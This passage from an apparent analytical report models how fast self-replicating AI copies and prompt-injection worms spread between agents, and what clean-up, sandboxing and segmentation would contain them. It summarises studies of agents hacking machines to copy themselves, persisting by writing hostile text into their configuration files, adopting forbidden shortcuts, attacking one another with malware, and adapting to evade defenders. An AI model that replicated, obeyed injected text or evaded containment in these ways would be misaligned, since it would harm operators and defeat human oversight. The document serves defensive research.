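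Each copy is also fragile because it needs 15 boxes and stops when any one of them goes offline, unless other boxes hold spare parts of the model. If half of all infected boxes went offline every 30 days, half of the copies would stop working every two days. By the threshold condition, an outbreak with a doubling time of three days would shrink. A replicator would therefore need spare boxes, which would make it larger and probably slower to set up.

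Large botnets already exist, so the supply of devices is not the main limit. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. One botnet, Kimwolf, had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined computing power of only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre graphics processor. Reaching that number from one copy would take 17 doublings, or between seven and fifteen weeks at three to six days each. An attacker who already controlled the botnet could install the model everywhere at once, so the doubling time would no longer matter.

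### How do these times compare with Code Red and Slammer?

In all of the estimates, AI models spread more slowly than Code Red, and in most of them, by a very large factor. An ordinary worm repeats the same short attack, while the Toronto worm needs hundreds of calls to its model for each target. Guan and colleagues expect the slower spread to give defenders more time for now, but less as models and hardware improve.

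More time helps defenders only if somebody notices the outbreak. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, one infected machine would become about 256 if the number doubled every 1.25 days, or about ten if it doubled every three days. At the simulator's rate, the worm would have run out of suitable machines long before then.

The figures below for Code Red and Slammer come from real Internet outbreaks. For AI, experiments have measured how long it takes to make one copy and how long a worm takes to spread to half of a small network, but nobody has measured sustained exponential growth.

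| Outbreak or experiment | What multiplies | Doubling time | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Infected hosts | 8.5 seconds | Measured |
| Code Red, 2001 | Infected hosts | About 25 minutes | Measured, from counts and fitted curves |
| Palisade simulator, Opus 4.6 | AI copies | About 53 minutes | Extrapolated, with unlimited targets and no search |
| Palisade success rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | AI copies | About 3 hours | Extrapolated, with 45 minutes per attempt |
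| Toronto worm | Infected machines | About 1 to 1.25 days | Extrapolated from a measured five days to half of 33 machines; growth was not exponential |
| Anthropic TV boxes | AI copies, each on 15 boxes | About 3 to 6 days, or up to 12 with failures | Extrapolated from the speed of the model |

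## How fast do hostile instructions spread between AI agents?

Hostile instructions can spread between AI agents as text, without moving any model weights. An agent that obeys the instructions repeats them in a message, a document or a shared memory, where the next agent reads them. By contrast, a model that copies itself has to move gigabytes of weights onto suitable hardware.

Researchers first demonstrated hostile instructions spreading between AI agents in 2024, with the email worm Morris II, the image attack Agent Smith, and Prompt Infection, in which Lee and Tiwari spread text among agents working in the same team. Wang and Saxena observe that such attacks exploit an agent's tendency to follow instructions, which also makes it useful, so developers can't simply patch it out. In their view, defences make an agent less likely to follow hostile instructions but leave some chance that it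 will.

R is estimated as the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the chance that a reader both obeys the message and passes it on. That chance is taken from published tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one set of tests, obeyed 10.7% of the time, so R passes 1 once ten agents read each message. With ten readers, one compromised agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, and with 20 readers the chance is 85%. These are upper estimates, because the tests measured whether a model obeyed, not whether it also passed the text on.

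### Two reproduction numbers for one worm

*AgentWorm*, published in March 2026, reports much higher values of R. Its worm targets OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. The hostile text gets an agent to save it in the agent's configuration file, which the agent reads at every start and treats as authoritative. In 2,250 trials with five models, the share of attacks that succeeded at every stage (saving the text, acting on it and passing it on) ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

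The paper assumes that every agent meets five others per interaction cycle. Multiplying five by 40% and by 84% gives an R range of 2.0 to 4.2, but a few lines later the paper gives a range of 21 to 32 for the same worm and models.

The lower figures count new infections per cycle. The higher ones count infections over the whole time that an agent stays infected, assuming that operators clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle. If b is the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle and g is the share cleaned per cycle, the paper converts both into continuous rates and divides one by the other:

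R = ln(1 + b) / −ln(1 − g)

With g at 5%, this gives 21 for b = 2.0 and 32 for b = 4.2. Only this version matches the definition of the reproduction number used here, and it depends heavily on clean-up. If operators cleaned half of all infected agents per cycle, the reproduction number would fall to between 1.6 and 2.4, but b would not change.

The formula also shows how much clean-up would stop the worm. After one cycle, each infected agent has become 1 + b infected agents, of which a share 1 − g remains after cleaning. The outbreak shrinks if (1 + b)(1 − g) is below 1, which means

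g > b/(1 + b)

The clean-up threshold is 67% per cycle for b = 2.0 and 81% for b = 4.2. *AgentWorm* concludes that clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, but it tested only rates of 5% and 50%, both below these thresholds. In its own results, cleaning half of the agents is enough to end the outbreak when agents meet only one other agent per cycle.

The conclusion may still be right in practice, because the thresholds assume that operators can clean an agent in the same cycle in which it catches the worm. If every infected agent has a full cycle to spread the worm first, it infects two to four others before anyone acts, and even perfect clean-up comes too late. In a continuous-time model, containment requires the average infection to last less than 0.9 cycles for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.6 cycles for MiniMax-M2.5. Containment therefore depends on how fast operators react, as it does when they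 block infected machines one at a time.

These estimates are projections. The trials tested whether one infected agent could infect another, and a further 90 chains followed the worm from agent to agent for up to five hops. No test placed an infected agent among five others, let alone 40,000. The value of b also depends on allowing the worm up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight turns of conversation. Counting only first attempts, Kimi-K2.5's success rate falls from 40% to 22%, and b falls to 1.1.

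The paper's b is too low in one respect, because the overall success rate leaves out agents that refuse to carry out the harmful command but still pass the worm on. Calculated from the rate at which agents passed the text on, b would be 2.8 to 4.8. Restricting which commands agents could run stopped all of the harmful actions, but about 70% of attacks still produced an agent that spread the worm. Running the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment whose changes disappear afterwards, stopped the spread completely because the agent could no longer alter its own configuration. None of the 50 configuration files that people had published from their own installations had the sandbox switched on.

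### The text changes as it spreads

A worm like Slammer sends an exact copy of itself to every victim, but an agent often rewords a message before passing it on, so the chance of infection can change from hop to hop. In *AgentWorm*, hostile text succeeded on 74% of hops when agents had to rewrite it themselves, compared with 96% when they only recommended a software package containing it.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to evolve texts that promote an idea and include a request to spread it, then tracked how the texts changed over ten hops between agents. Pairs of agents chatted briefly, then lost their context and kept only their files. Many texts kept spreading just as well while their original message faded. One that had promoted American dominance was, by the end, about how much agents depended on Linux servers.

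This makes it harder to define an infected session. Counting only sessions that contain the original message would miss many that still spread something, but counting every session that spreads something would include many harmless ones. A filter that looks for fixed wording has the same problem as one that tries to recognise a polymorphic worm. However, the most durable texts told agents to copy them word for word, which should make those texts easier to filter.

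Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. In teams of six coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted a text calling for AI to dominate humans, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*. Even the strongest one, which told agents not to change their configuration on a stranger's instructions, only reduced the average success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts per cycle, b would still be about 1.9. Warnings were probably less effective here because the worm puts its instructions in the same trusted file as the warning, and agents tended to follow whichever was more specific. An estimate should therefore not assume that a warning will work as well against one attack as it did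 against another.

### An outbreak through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring an epidemic. Its agents are personal assistants with private memories and no way to message each other. They only read and write documents for their users, and the users share those documents. An assistant that reads an infected document may save the hostile instructions to memory and later include them in a document it writes.

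The largest simulations had 30 people with one assistant each, sharing documents over up to 60 time steps. Each outbreak started with three infected documents. The researchers ran three such populations with each of four models and traced who had infected whom, which let them count R directly. The last column of the table is derived from the early R and the median generation interval, T, using r = ln(R)/T.

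| Model | R, agents infected by step 15 | R, agents infected in steps 16–30 | Median generation interval | Implied early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 9 steps | 22 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 10 steps | 9 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 10 steps | 15 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 10 steps | 15 steps |
| All four | 1.66 | not given | 10 steps | 14 steps |

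R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, starts above 1 for every model and falls below 1 as uninfected agents run out. The outbreaks eventually reached 60–80% of agents for Luna and 90–100% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The early values come from only 19 to 30 agents per model. One agent that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's high early R, which would be about 1.4 without it.

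The doubling times need even more caution, because growth in the simulations was roughly linear, at about one newly infected agent every two steps. Going from three infected agents to 30 takes little more than three doublings. These populations, like the Toronto worm's network of 33 machines, are therefore too small to show whether growth would be exponential in larger ones.

Limited exposure to infected documents slowed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. In smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected document adopted the hostile goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents read by clean assistants were infected. R therefore depends largely on who shares what with whom. The researchers set this sharing schedule and deliberately chose networks in which an outbreak would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. The R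 of 1.66 applies to those networks and is weak evidence of what R would be in any particular office.

The attack in the main experiments also relied on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their documents to this server, which restored the hostile text to its original form. A version without the server, tested on a different model, fully infected only 21% of assistants in the smaller simulations, mostly because assistants left the hostile text out of what they wrote. An organisation that restricts which outside servers its agents can contact would face something closer to this weaker version.

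Finding a text that spreads took more work for some models than for others. The search took 109 test runs and less than $2 of model use for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 4,002 runs and about $200 for Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, although their best texts were already reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. More resistant models cost more to attack, but so far not enough to deter a serious attacker.

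Resetting an infected assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because documents it has already written can infect it again. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed when somebody read an old file. The removal rate therefore has to include documents as well as sessions. An outbreak can be called contained only after a period without new infections that is longer than the time people keep opening old files.

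### Superspreading

An average R also hides large differences between agents. Among agents infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 62% of all infections. Epidemiologists call this *superspreading* and describe it with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few cases cause most of the infections and very large when cases differ only by chance. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a k of 0.79 for all models together, 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and more than 1,000 for Luna. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 are roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

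Superspreading makes outbreaks harder to forecast because more of them die out early, while the rest can grow explosively. With the usual statistical model (a negative binomial distribution), the probability q that an outbreak from one agent dies out satisfies

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

For an R of 1.66, q, the chance that an outbreak dies out, is 33% if k is very large and 64% if k is 0.79. Using each model's values of R and k, an outbreak would die out 68% of the time among Kimi-K2.6 agents and 56% of the time among Luna agents, even though Kimi-K2.6 has a much higher R. These percentages are rough, partly because agents infected late had little time to infect others, which makes k look smaller than it is. But they show why a few quiet days after a compromise are weak evidence that R is below 1, because the text may not have reached a widely read agent yet.

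Because of superspreading, defenders benefit from choosing carefully which agents to block. If they blocked everything written by a random 20% of agents, R would fall from 1.66 to about 1.33 and the outbreak would continue. If they could block the 20% that cause 62% of infections, R would fall to about 0.63 and the outbreak would die out.

The result would lie somewhere in between, because nobody knows in advance which agents will be in the top 20%. Some agents infect many others by luck. Luna showed no superspreading, yet its top 20% still caused 49% of infections. Readership is still a useful guide, since the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. An operator can measure readership before an incident and screen the most widely read agents' documents first.

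### When agents adopt each other's plans

After reports of OpenAI agents coordinating on unauthorised message boards, Wu and colleagues at Tencent proposed that forbidden shortcuts may also spread between agents without an attacker. They tested how readily agents adopt such shortcuts in 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software. Each model received a normal task, a direct request to do something forbidden, or a record of unfinished work in which an earlier agent was about to do the same forbidden thing, with an instruction to continue. Four models took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks, in 10–90% after a direct request, and in 40–95% after inheriting the unfinished work. GLM-5.3's rate was 20% after the direct request and 55% after inheriting the work. How often a model refuses direct requests can therefore be a poor guide to how easily it picks up bad behaviour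 from other agents.

The low rate on normal tasks is also less reassuring than it looks. Each model did each task only once, and a model with no failures in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Even a very low rate can produce failures in a large deployment. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300,000 independent decisions will go wrong.

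What happens next depends on R. In the simplest version of the model that Wu and colleagues propose, all sessions are alike and

R = dq

Here d is the average number of times an affected session hands work to another before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is now the probability that the recipient adopts the plan and can pass it on. Below the threshold, the average outbreak size is 1/(1 − R), as it is for worms, so one initial deviation affects an average of two sessions when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Close to the threshold, a small error in R has a large effect on this average. An operator who knows only that R is between 0.85 and 0.95 can only estimate that an incident will affect an average of between seven and 20 sessions.

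The benchmark's 40–95% measures how often agents took a harmful action, not how often they handed the plan on to others, so it is not a reliable value for q. If it were used as q, spread would require only 2.5 handoffs per session for the most resistant model and just over one for the least resistant. The benchmark also used records written by a modified model, and it did not measure how often agents exchange work or how quickly they recover. Wu and colleagues warn that R has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be read from their results.

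Most deployments contain several kinds of agents, and one R for each kind is not enough. The *next-generation matrix* lists how many agents of each kind one infected agent of each kind infects. The overall R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which infections grow per generation once the mix of agents has settled down. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers:

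| Infected agent | Networked agents it infects | Isolated agents it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Networked agents alone would have an R below 1, as would isolated agents alone, so tests on either kind would suggest that the system is safe. Together they have an R of 1.09 because infections pass between the two kinds in both directions. Halving the infections that pass from networked to isolated agents would lower R to 0.96 without changing how agents of the same kind communicate. An operator can use the matrix to identify which connection to restrict, provided that someone has measured its entries.

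### How long is a step?

These studies measure time in rounds, cycles or steps, but containment time must be in hours or days. The conversion depends on how often agents exchange text. The table uses the Agent Smith outbreak that grew from 1,024 agents to almost a million in under 32 rounds, the *AgentWorm* projections with 5% clean-up, and the early values of R from *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

| Study | Doubling time | If a unit lasts one minute | If it lasts one hour | If it lasts one day |
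|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Smith* | At most about 3 rounds | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| *AgentWorm* | 0.4 to 0.7 cycles | 26 to 40 seconds | 26 to 40 minutes | 10 to 16 hours |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 9 to 22 steps | 9 to 22 minutes | 9 to 22 hours | 9 to 22 days |

The only clock times come from an example in *AgentWorm*, where an agent received the hostile text and sent it to a newcomer just under two minutes later. Suppose agents needed two minutes for each of five contacts and never had to wait for the next one. A cycle would last two minutes if they handled all five at once, or ten if they handled them in turn. Infections would double every one to seven minutes, faster than Code Red. This is close to a worst case, since the newcomer in the example arrived within half a minute and real agents would soon run out of new contacts. Among office assistants that exchange a few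 documents a week, infections might take weeks to double.

If many agents read the same source, a doubling time may not describe the spread. Wang and Saxena found that 14 of 15 published designs for AI trading agents take news as input. In their simulated market, one fake headline made 400 agents sell within one decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run. No agent had passed anything to another, so finding and removing infected agents would not have helped. Automatically freezing orders, without waiting for the model, prevented the crash.

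## How do AI copies differ from infected hosts, and which differences break the equations?

No values of β and γ would have described the trading agents that crashed a simulated market, because they were all reacting to one headline. Most AI incidents would fit the equations better, but not perfectly, because the equations describe machines that are all alike, act alone and never change their behaviour. AI copies differ from infected hosts in at least seven ways, not all of them bad for defenders.

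### Copies need hardware and time to move

In the basic equation, a host starts infecting others the moment it catches the worm. An AI copy can't do anything until its weights have arrived. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes 1,120 seconds, about 19 minutes. At the same precision, a 500-billion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer even at a gigabit per second.

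| What has to move | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | 4 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| Model with 500 billion parameters | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

How transfer time affects growth depends on where a new machine gets the weights. If each copy uploads complete files through its own connection, it can finish only one upload per transfer time, so the number of copies can at most double in that time. But Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could download its weights again from a public site. One copy could then start downloads on many machines at once, and the transfer time would delay each new copy without limiting their number.

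If L is the delay and copies are removed at the same rate γ while they are being set up, the growth rate r satisfies

r + γ = βe^(−(r+γ)L)

If a download takes time L, the copies that become active now began downloading L ago, when there were fewer copies to start them. At the simulated Code Red's contact rate of 3 per hour, with no removal, infections double every 14 minutes without a delay, every 24 minutes with a 19-minute delay, and every 62 minutes with a 2.2-hour delay. If the copies had to upload a terabyte themselves, doubling would take 2.2 hours. The delay hardly matters in a slow outbreak. A 2.2-hour delay would lengthen a doubling time of 1.25 days to 1.31 days.

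The time needed to transfer a model's weights is a lower limit on the generation interval, which can be much longer. In Palisade's chain from Canada to India, each step took 54 minutes on average. The model had 27 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights would cross a gigabit connection in about seven minutes. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers stopped the chain after three steps, while the last copy was still working, so three steps was not necessarily the limit.

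Hardware also puts a ceiling on the number of copies. If only K of the vulnerable machines can run the model, K replaces N:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/K) − γI

If only one vulnerable machine in a hundred is powerful enough to run the model, the maximum number of infected machines is a hundred times lower. A copy that searches at random also finds suitable machines a hundred times less often, so the infection rate β falls by the same factor. An expert quoted by Live Science thought resource needs alone ruled out self-replication by a model as powerful as Claude Mythos. A copy on a rented server also stops when it can't pay, which raises the removal rate γ without any action by defenders.

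All of this makes containment easier, but only when weights have to move. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like those built with OpenClaw, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text define such an agent. The agent can copy that text to another server in under a second and keep using a company-hosted model. This creates new agent sessions, not new AI copies. The delay almost vanishes, but the agent now depends on a model provider, a hosting company and a source of funds, any of which could cut it off. The essay warns that agents could switch to another provider, and that open models will make this easier.

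### One patch no longer empties the pool

Every copy of Code Red used the same flaw, so one patch protected a machine completely and the number of vulnerable machines could only fall. The Toronto worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* chose a method for each target. It found documented software flaws in about 80% of attempts, and more general mistakes, such as default passwords or badly configured services, in 83%. Its success rates at exploiting them were also close, at 52% and 55%. The general mistakes are a bigger problem for containment because no software update will fix a bad password.

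Suppose that ten weaknesses each affect a random 30% of machines. A worm that can use only one of them can infect 30% of machines, and one patch stops it. A worm that can use all ten can infect 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and if every owner fixes one weakness, it can still infect 96%. If R would be 5 with every machine vulnerable, defenders have to bring the vulnerable share below 20% to get R below 1. Fixing nine of the ten weaknesses isn't enough, because the last one still leaves 30% of machines vulnerable, which makes R 1.5.

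New flaws can also refill the pool. For two of the recent flaws that the Toronto worm used, it needed only a single document of published instructions. Guan and colleagues expect that such a worm could take up new flaws within hours of their publication. Let ν be the rate at which new flaws open a secure machine, and u the rate at which owners close the flaws on a vulnerable one. Before an outbreak, the number of vulnerable machines S changes at the rate

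dS/dt = ν(N − S) − uS

and settles at S/N = ν/(ν + u). Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a usable new flaw opens each secure machine every 90 days on average. If owners close flaws with a half-life of nine days, 13% of machines are vulnerable at any moment. With a half-life of 43 days, 41% are. (Nine and 43 days are the two medians for patching from Qualys and Verizon.) R then never falls to zero through patching, and it stays below 1 only if owners patch fast enough all the time.

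This makes containment harder only for defences that work by fixing flaws. Dividing a network into segments that can't reach each other still stops a worm from crossing between them, whatever flaws it can exploit.

### Some machines do the reasoning for others

The basic equations also treat every infected machine as equally dangerous. In the Toronto design, infected machines without a graphics processor send their requests to a machine that has one, and switch to another if that machine is overloaded or goes offline.

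Two types of machine are enough for a useful model. Let G be the number of infected machines that can run the model and W the number that can't. Suppose the supply of reasoning limits how fast the worm can attack. One strong machine supports b new infections a day, a share s of the new victims are strong, and defenders remove strong and weak machines at rates γ₁ and γ₂:

dG/dt = sbG − γ₁G

dW/dt = (1 − s)bG − γ₂W

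W does not appear in the first equation, so cleaning weak machines does nothing to slow the growth. The reproduction number is the number of strong machines that one strong machine infects:

R = sb/γ₁

The Toronto results give a very rough value for b. The worm infected about three machines a day using two graphics processors per run (15 runs shared 30), so each processor supported about 1.5 infections a day. Five of the 33 machines, or 15%, were meant to be strong. With these values and no clean-up, the number of strong machines would double every three days, and defenders would stop the growth if they found them within 4.4 days on average. If only 1% of machines were strong, the doubling time would be 46 days and defenders would have more than two months.

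The model also predicts stretches of linear growth. With 15% strong machines, a worm that starts on one of them infects others at a steady 1.5 a day, and infects six or seven on average before it reaches a second strong machine. An exponential curve fitted to those first days would give a doubling time that kept getting longer as more days were included.

While reasoning is plentiful, a different formula applies. If every infected machine can attack freely and infects a others per day, then

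R = a(s/γ₁ + (1 − s)/γ₂)

and cleaning weak machines helps after all. A real outbreak could begin this way and run short of reasoning later.

Unequal machines make containment easier if defenders can tell which ones are running the model. If defenders remove half of the strong machines every two days, R in the 15% example is about 0.65, even if nobody cleans the weak ones. But the weak machines remain infected and can start attacking again once they connect to another machine running the model. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using stolen access keys for commercial models. A worm with such keys would depend much less on strong machines, at least until the model's provider cancelled the keys.

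### Growth can require a minimum population

In the models so far, twice as many copies cause twice as many new infections until targets or hardware run short. This is no longer true if copies become more capable when there are more of them.

Ecologists call a similar pattern the *Allee effect*, after Warder Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Under a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this to AI agents that break into computers to deploy more agents.

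They begin with agents that work independently. In each interval of length τ, every agent makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ agents on average, while a share μ of existing agents is lost. The population N changes at the rate

τ·dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The outbreak grows if q is above μ/κ, which is the usual condition that R = κq/μ is above 1. The size of the population doesn't affect this threshold.

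Agents that cooperate make one joint attempt per interval, and q becomes p(N), which rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka picture the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a fixed factor and solves a fixed share of the cases that were still failing. If N agents can divide the search without duplicating work, this gives

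p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−θ)

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents. The constant θ is the gain from collaboration (they write it as β, which here already means the contact rate). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ · ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/θ)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. Growth requires a rate of 20%, so the population would shrink. With θ at 0.035, the critical population is about 463, so deploying 1,000 of the same agents would be unsafe even if the laboratory had correctly concluded that 16 were safe.

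The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Crawley and Tanaka fitted θ to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, the critical population in the example falls from about 1,800 to 88. If defenders raised the loss rate by half, so that growth required a success rate of 30%, the critical population would rise from 463 to about 21,000. If a better AI model raised the tested success rate from 10% to 15%, it would fall from 463 to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits, which have three data points each, only as a check that their theory does not contradict the data, and say it is not meant to make precise predictions.

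Other assumptions about teamwork give different results. If a shared communication channel limits how much useful work the agents can do together, the critical population in the example is about 550, and below a certain θ every population shrinks. If the effort of coordinating eventually outweighs the extra work, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

The most questionable assumption seems to be that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population. This would be reasonable if the attempt opened a large cloud account in which every agent could start more agents. If it instead opened a fixed number of machines, m, the population could never stay above m/μ, because losses rise with N while additions do not.

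Copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate either. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model each had to convert a shared program into a different programming language, and attacked one another with self-replicating malware. The Toronto copies did cooperate, reserving targets so that no two attacked the same machine and sharing any passwords they found. Their growth did not speed up as their numbers rose, but the experiment was too small to rule out such an effect.

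A related effect can occur when two kinds of agent need each other. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) analyses two lineages that help each other reproduce. If their starting numbers fall within a certain region, the controls guarantee that a bound on the total population shrinks by a tenth at every step. The population grows under the same rules when it begins at a specified larger size.

An Allee effect can make containment faster or slower. Defenders who push the population below the critical size can let the remaining copies die out, which is much easier than finding every one. But a deployment that already runs thousands of sessions may start above the critical size, and its growth per agent would then speed up as it got larger. In the example, a population of 10,000 grows nearly four times as fast, per agent, as one of 1,000. A doubling time measured early in such an outbreak would therefore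 overestimate later doubling times.

### Copies share the same weights

Under the removal rate γ, defenders deal with each infected machine separately. Copies of one model have the same weights, so defenders might find one method that works against all of them. They could recognise the weights file by its *fingerprint*, a short code computed from its contents, or find an input that reliably makes the model stop. Ordinary worms had this weakness too. All copies of Slammer looked alike, which let filters catch them.

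A method of this kind removes a share f of all copies at once, instead of a steady share per hour:

I after = (1 − f) × I before

Removing a fraction f of the copies sets the outbreak back by log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings. Removing 99% sets it back by 6.6 doublings, which gives defenders about six hours at the rate in Palisade's simulator, or 20 days if copies double every three days. Defenders have to use that time to find the remaining 1%, which probably survived because the removal method does not work on them.

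The estimate also has to include the probability that the method works. If a fingerprint has a 90% chance of catching every copy and a 10% chance of catching none, it removes 90% of copies on average, but a forecast of 90% removal would be wrong whether the fingerprint worked or failed.

A fingerprint is most useful for stolen weights, because no copy outside the owner's machines is legitimate. With an open-weight model, it would also match the many copies that people run lawfully, so defenders would need some other sign of compromise. Small changes to the weights would also change a simple fingerprint. The Toronto worm left other consistent traces, such as connections to unusual ports and the repeated use of stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues caution that it left these traces only because they had not designed it to hide, and that a future attacker could use the model's reasoning to avoid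 detection.

Shared weights therefore tend to make containment easier, but a defender should not count on it before testing the method against actual copies.

### Behaviour can change when defenders respond

With the differences discussed so far, β and γ can still be measured, at least in principle. But a system with a goal may behave differently once defenders start to act. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists adaptive evasion and persistence under defender response among the abilities that AI could add to a worm. In the Toronto experiments, the agent several times rewrote its own code after failed attempts, sometimes to get around local security controls. The researchers concluded that any containment mechanism had to run where the agent could not reach it.

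The equation then becomes

dI/dt = β(D)·I − γ(D)·I

where D stands for what defenders are doing. Measurements from before the response no longer tell defenders what happens after it. Suppose copies cause 0.4 new infections a day and defenders remove them at a rate of 0.5 a day. R is 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. If the copies then become less active, β might fall to 0.1 and γ, because they are harder to notice, to 0.05. R is now 2, and the number of copies doubles every two weeks.

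Defenders might not see this happening. They observe only the copies they detect, and if a share δ of copies is detectable, the count of detected copies grows at the rate

r + (1/δ)·dδ/dt

A falling count of detected copies can mean that the outbreak is shrinking, or that the copies are getting better at hiding while their number rises. Defenders can't tell which from the count alone, so they would need an independent check, such as a complete inspection of a random sample of machines.

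Copies can also adapt without any plan. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that agents defined by text files change whenever they add something to those files, and that the versions that spread best will become more common. Defenders contribute to this selection by removing the copies that are easiest to find. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, each causing 0.5 new infections a day. Defenders remove 9,990 of them at a rate of 1 per copy per day, but the other ten have a habit, which their own copies inherit, that lowers the rate to 0.25. The total falls for ten days, to about 190, and then rises, reaching 10,000 again after four weeks. A defender who measured only during the first week would have concluded that the removal rate was steady and the outbreak was nearly over.

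Human authors also adapted their malware, which is a good objection to treating any of this as new. When defenders blocked Conficker's domain names, its authors released a version that was harder to block. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests, but the malware was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. Epidemic models remained useful for such malware, so perhaps they will for AI copies too.

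Human authors needed weeks or months to change a worm, whereas an AI copy can change its approach during a single infection. Whether the equations hold depends on how long the rates stay constant compared with how fast the outbreak grows. The version of Code Red that spread widely appeared a week after the first. At a doubling time of 25 minutes, a week is about 400 doublings, so there would have been time to measure the new version's rates and use them for the rest of the outbreak. The Toronto worm took about a day to double and revised its plans many times while attacking one machine. If its copies adapted to defenders as readily, the rates could change several times before anyone had observed one doubling.

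The reply makes a persuasive case that this could happen, but there is little evidence about whether it would. The Toronto copies changed their plans to get past obstacles on particular machines, but the network had no active defence. Nobody has measured how the contact and removal rates of AI copies change when defenders pursue them. Present models might adapt clumsily, and their average rates might stay fairly steady. An estimate should not assume this, because if the assumption were wrong, the estimate would be too optimistic about containment.

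### A few copies can matter more than many

Containment time is based on the number of copies, which makes sense if each copy does about the same harm. This is roughly true of worms that flood networks, but an AI copy with access to a bank's payment system may be more dangerous than thousands of copies on household devices.

The equations of spread still work in this case, but the number that matters is different. Suppose each copy has a small chance λ per day of causing some serious and irreversible harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is

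1 − exp(−λ × copy-days)

where copy-days are the number of active copies added up over every day of the outbreak. If one copy grows to 100 with a doubling time of three days, and defenders then remove half every day until one is left, the total is about 570 copy-days in just under four weeks. With λ at 1 in 1,000, the chance of serious harm is 43%. One copy in a privileged position, with λ at 1 in 50, carries the same risk in about the same time without ever replicating. Defenders should then remove the most dangerous copies first, even if that makes the total fall more slowly.

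A few survivors can also restart the outbreak. If R returns to 2, three surviving copies have an 88% chance of starting a lasting new outbreak. If a strong Allee effect applied, the same three would probably die out. Nobody has shown that it does, so it is safer to plan for a restart and set the threshold for containment very low.

### Which differences break the equations?

| Difference | What has to change in the estimate | Effect on containment | How serious for the equations |
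|---|---|---|---|
| Copies need hardware and a transfer of weights | Add a delay L and replace N with K | Easier | Only parameters change |
| Harm does not follow the number of copies | Lower the threshold, or count copy-days | Harder | Only parameters change |
| Copies can use many weaknesses | Let the pool of vulnerable machines refill | Harder | Needs a richer model |
| Some machines serve the others | Use two types of machine | Easier, if defenders can find the strong ones | Needs a richer model |
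| Copies may cooperate | Let the growth rate depend on N | Easier below the critical size, harder above it | Needs a richer model |
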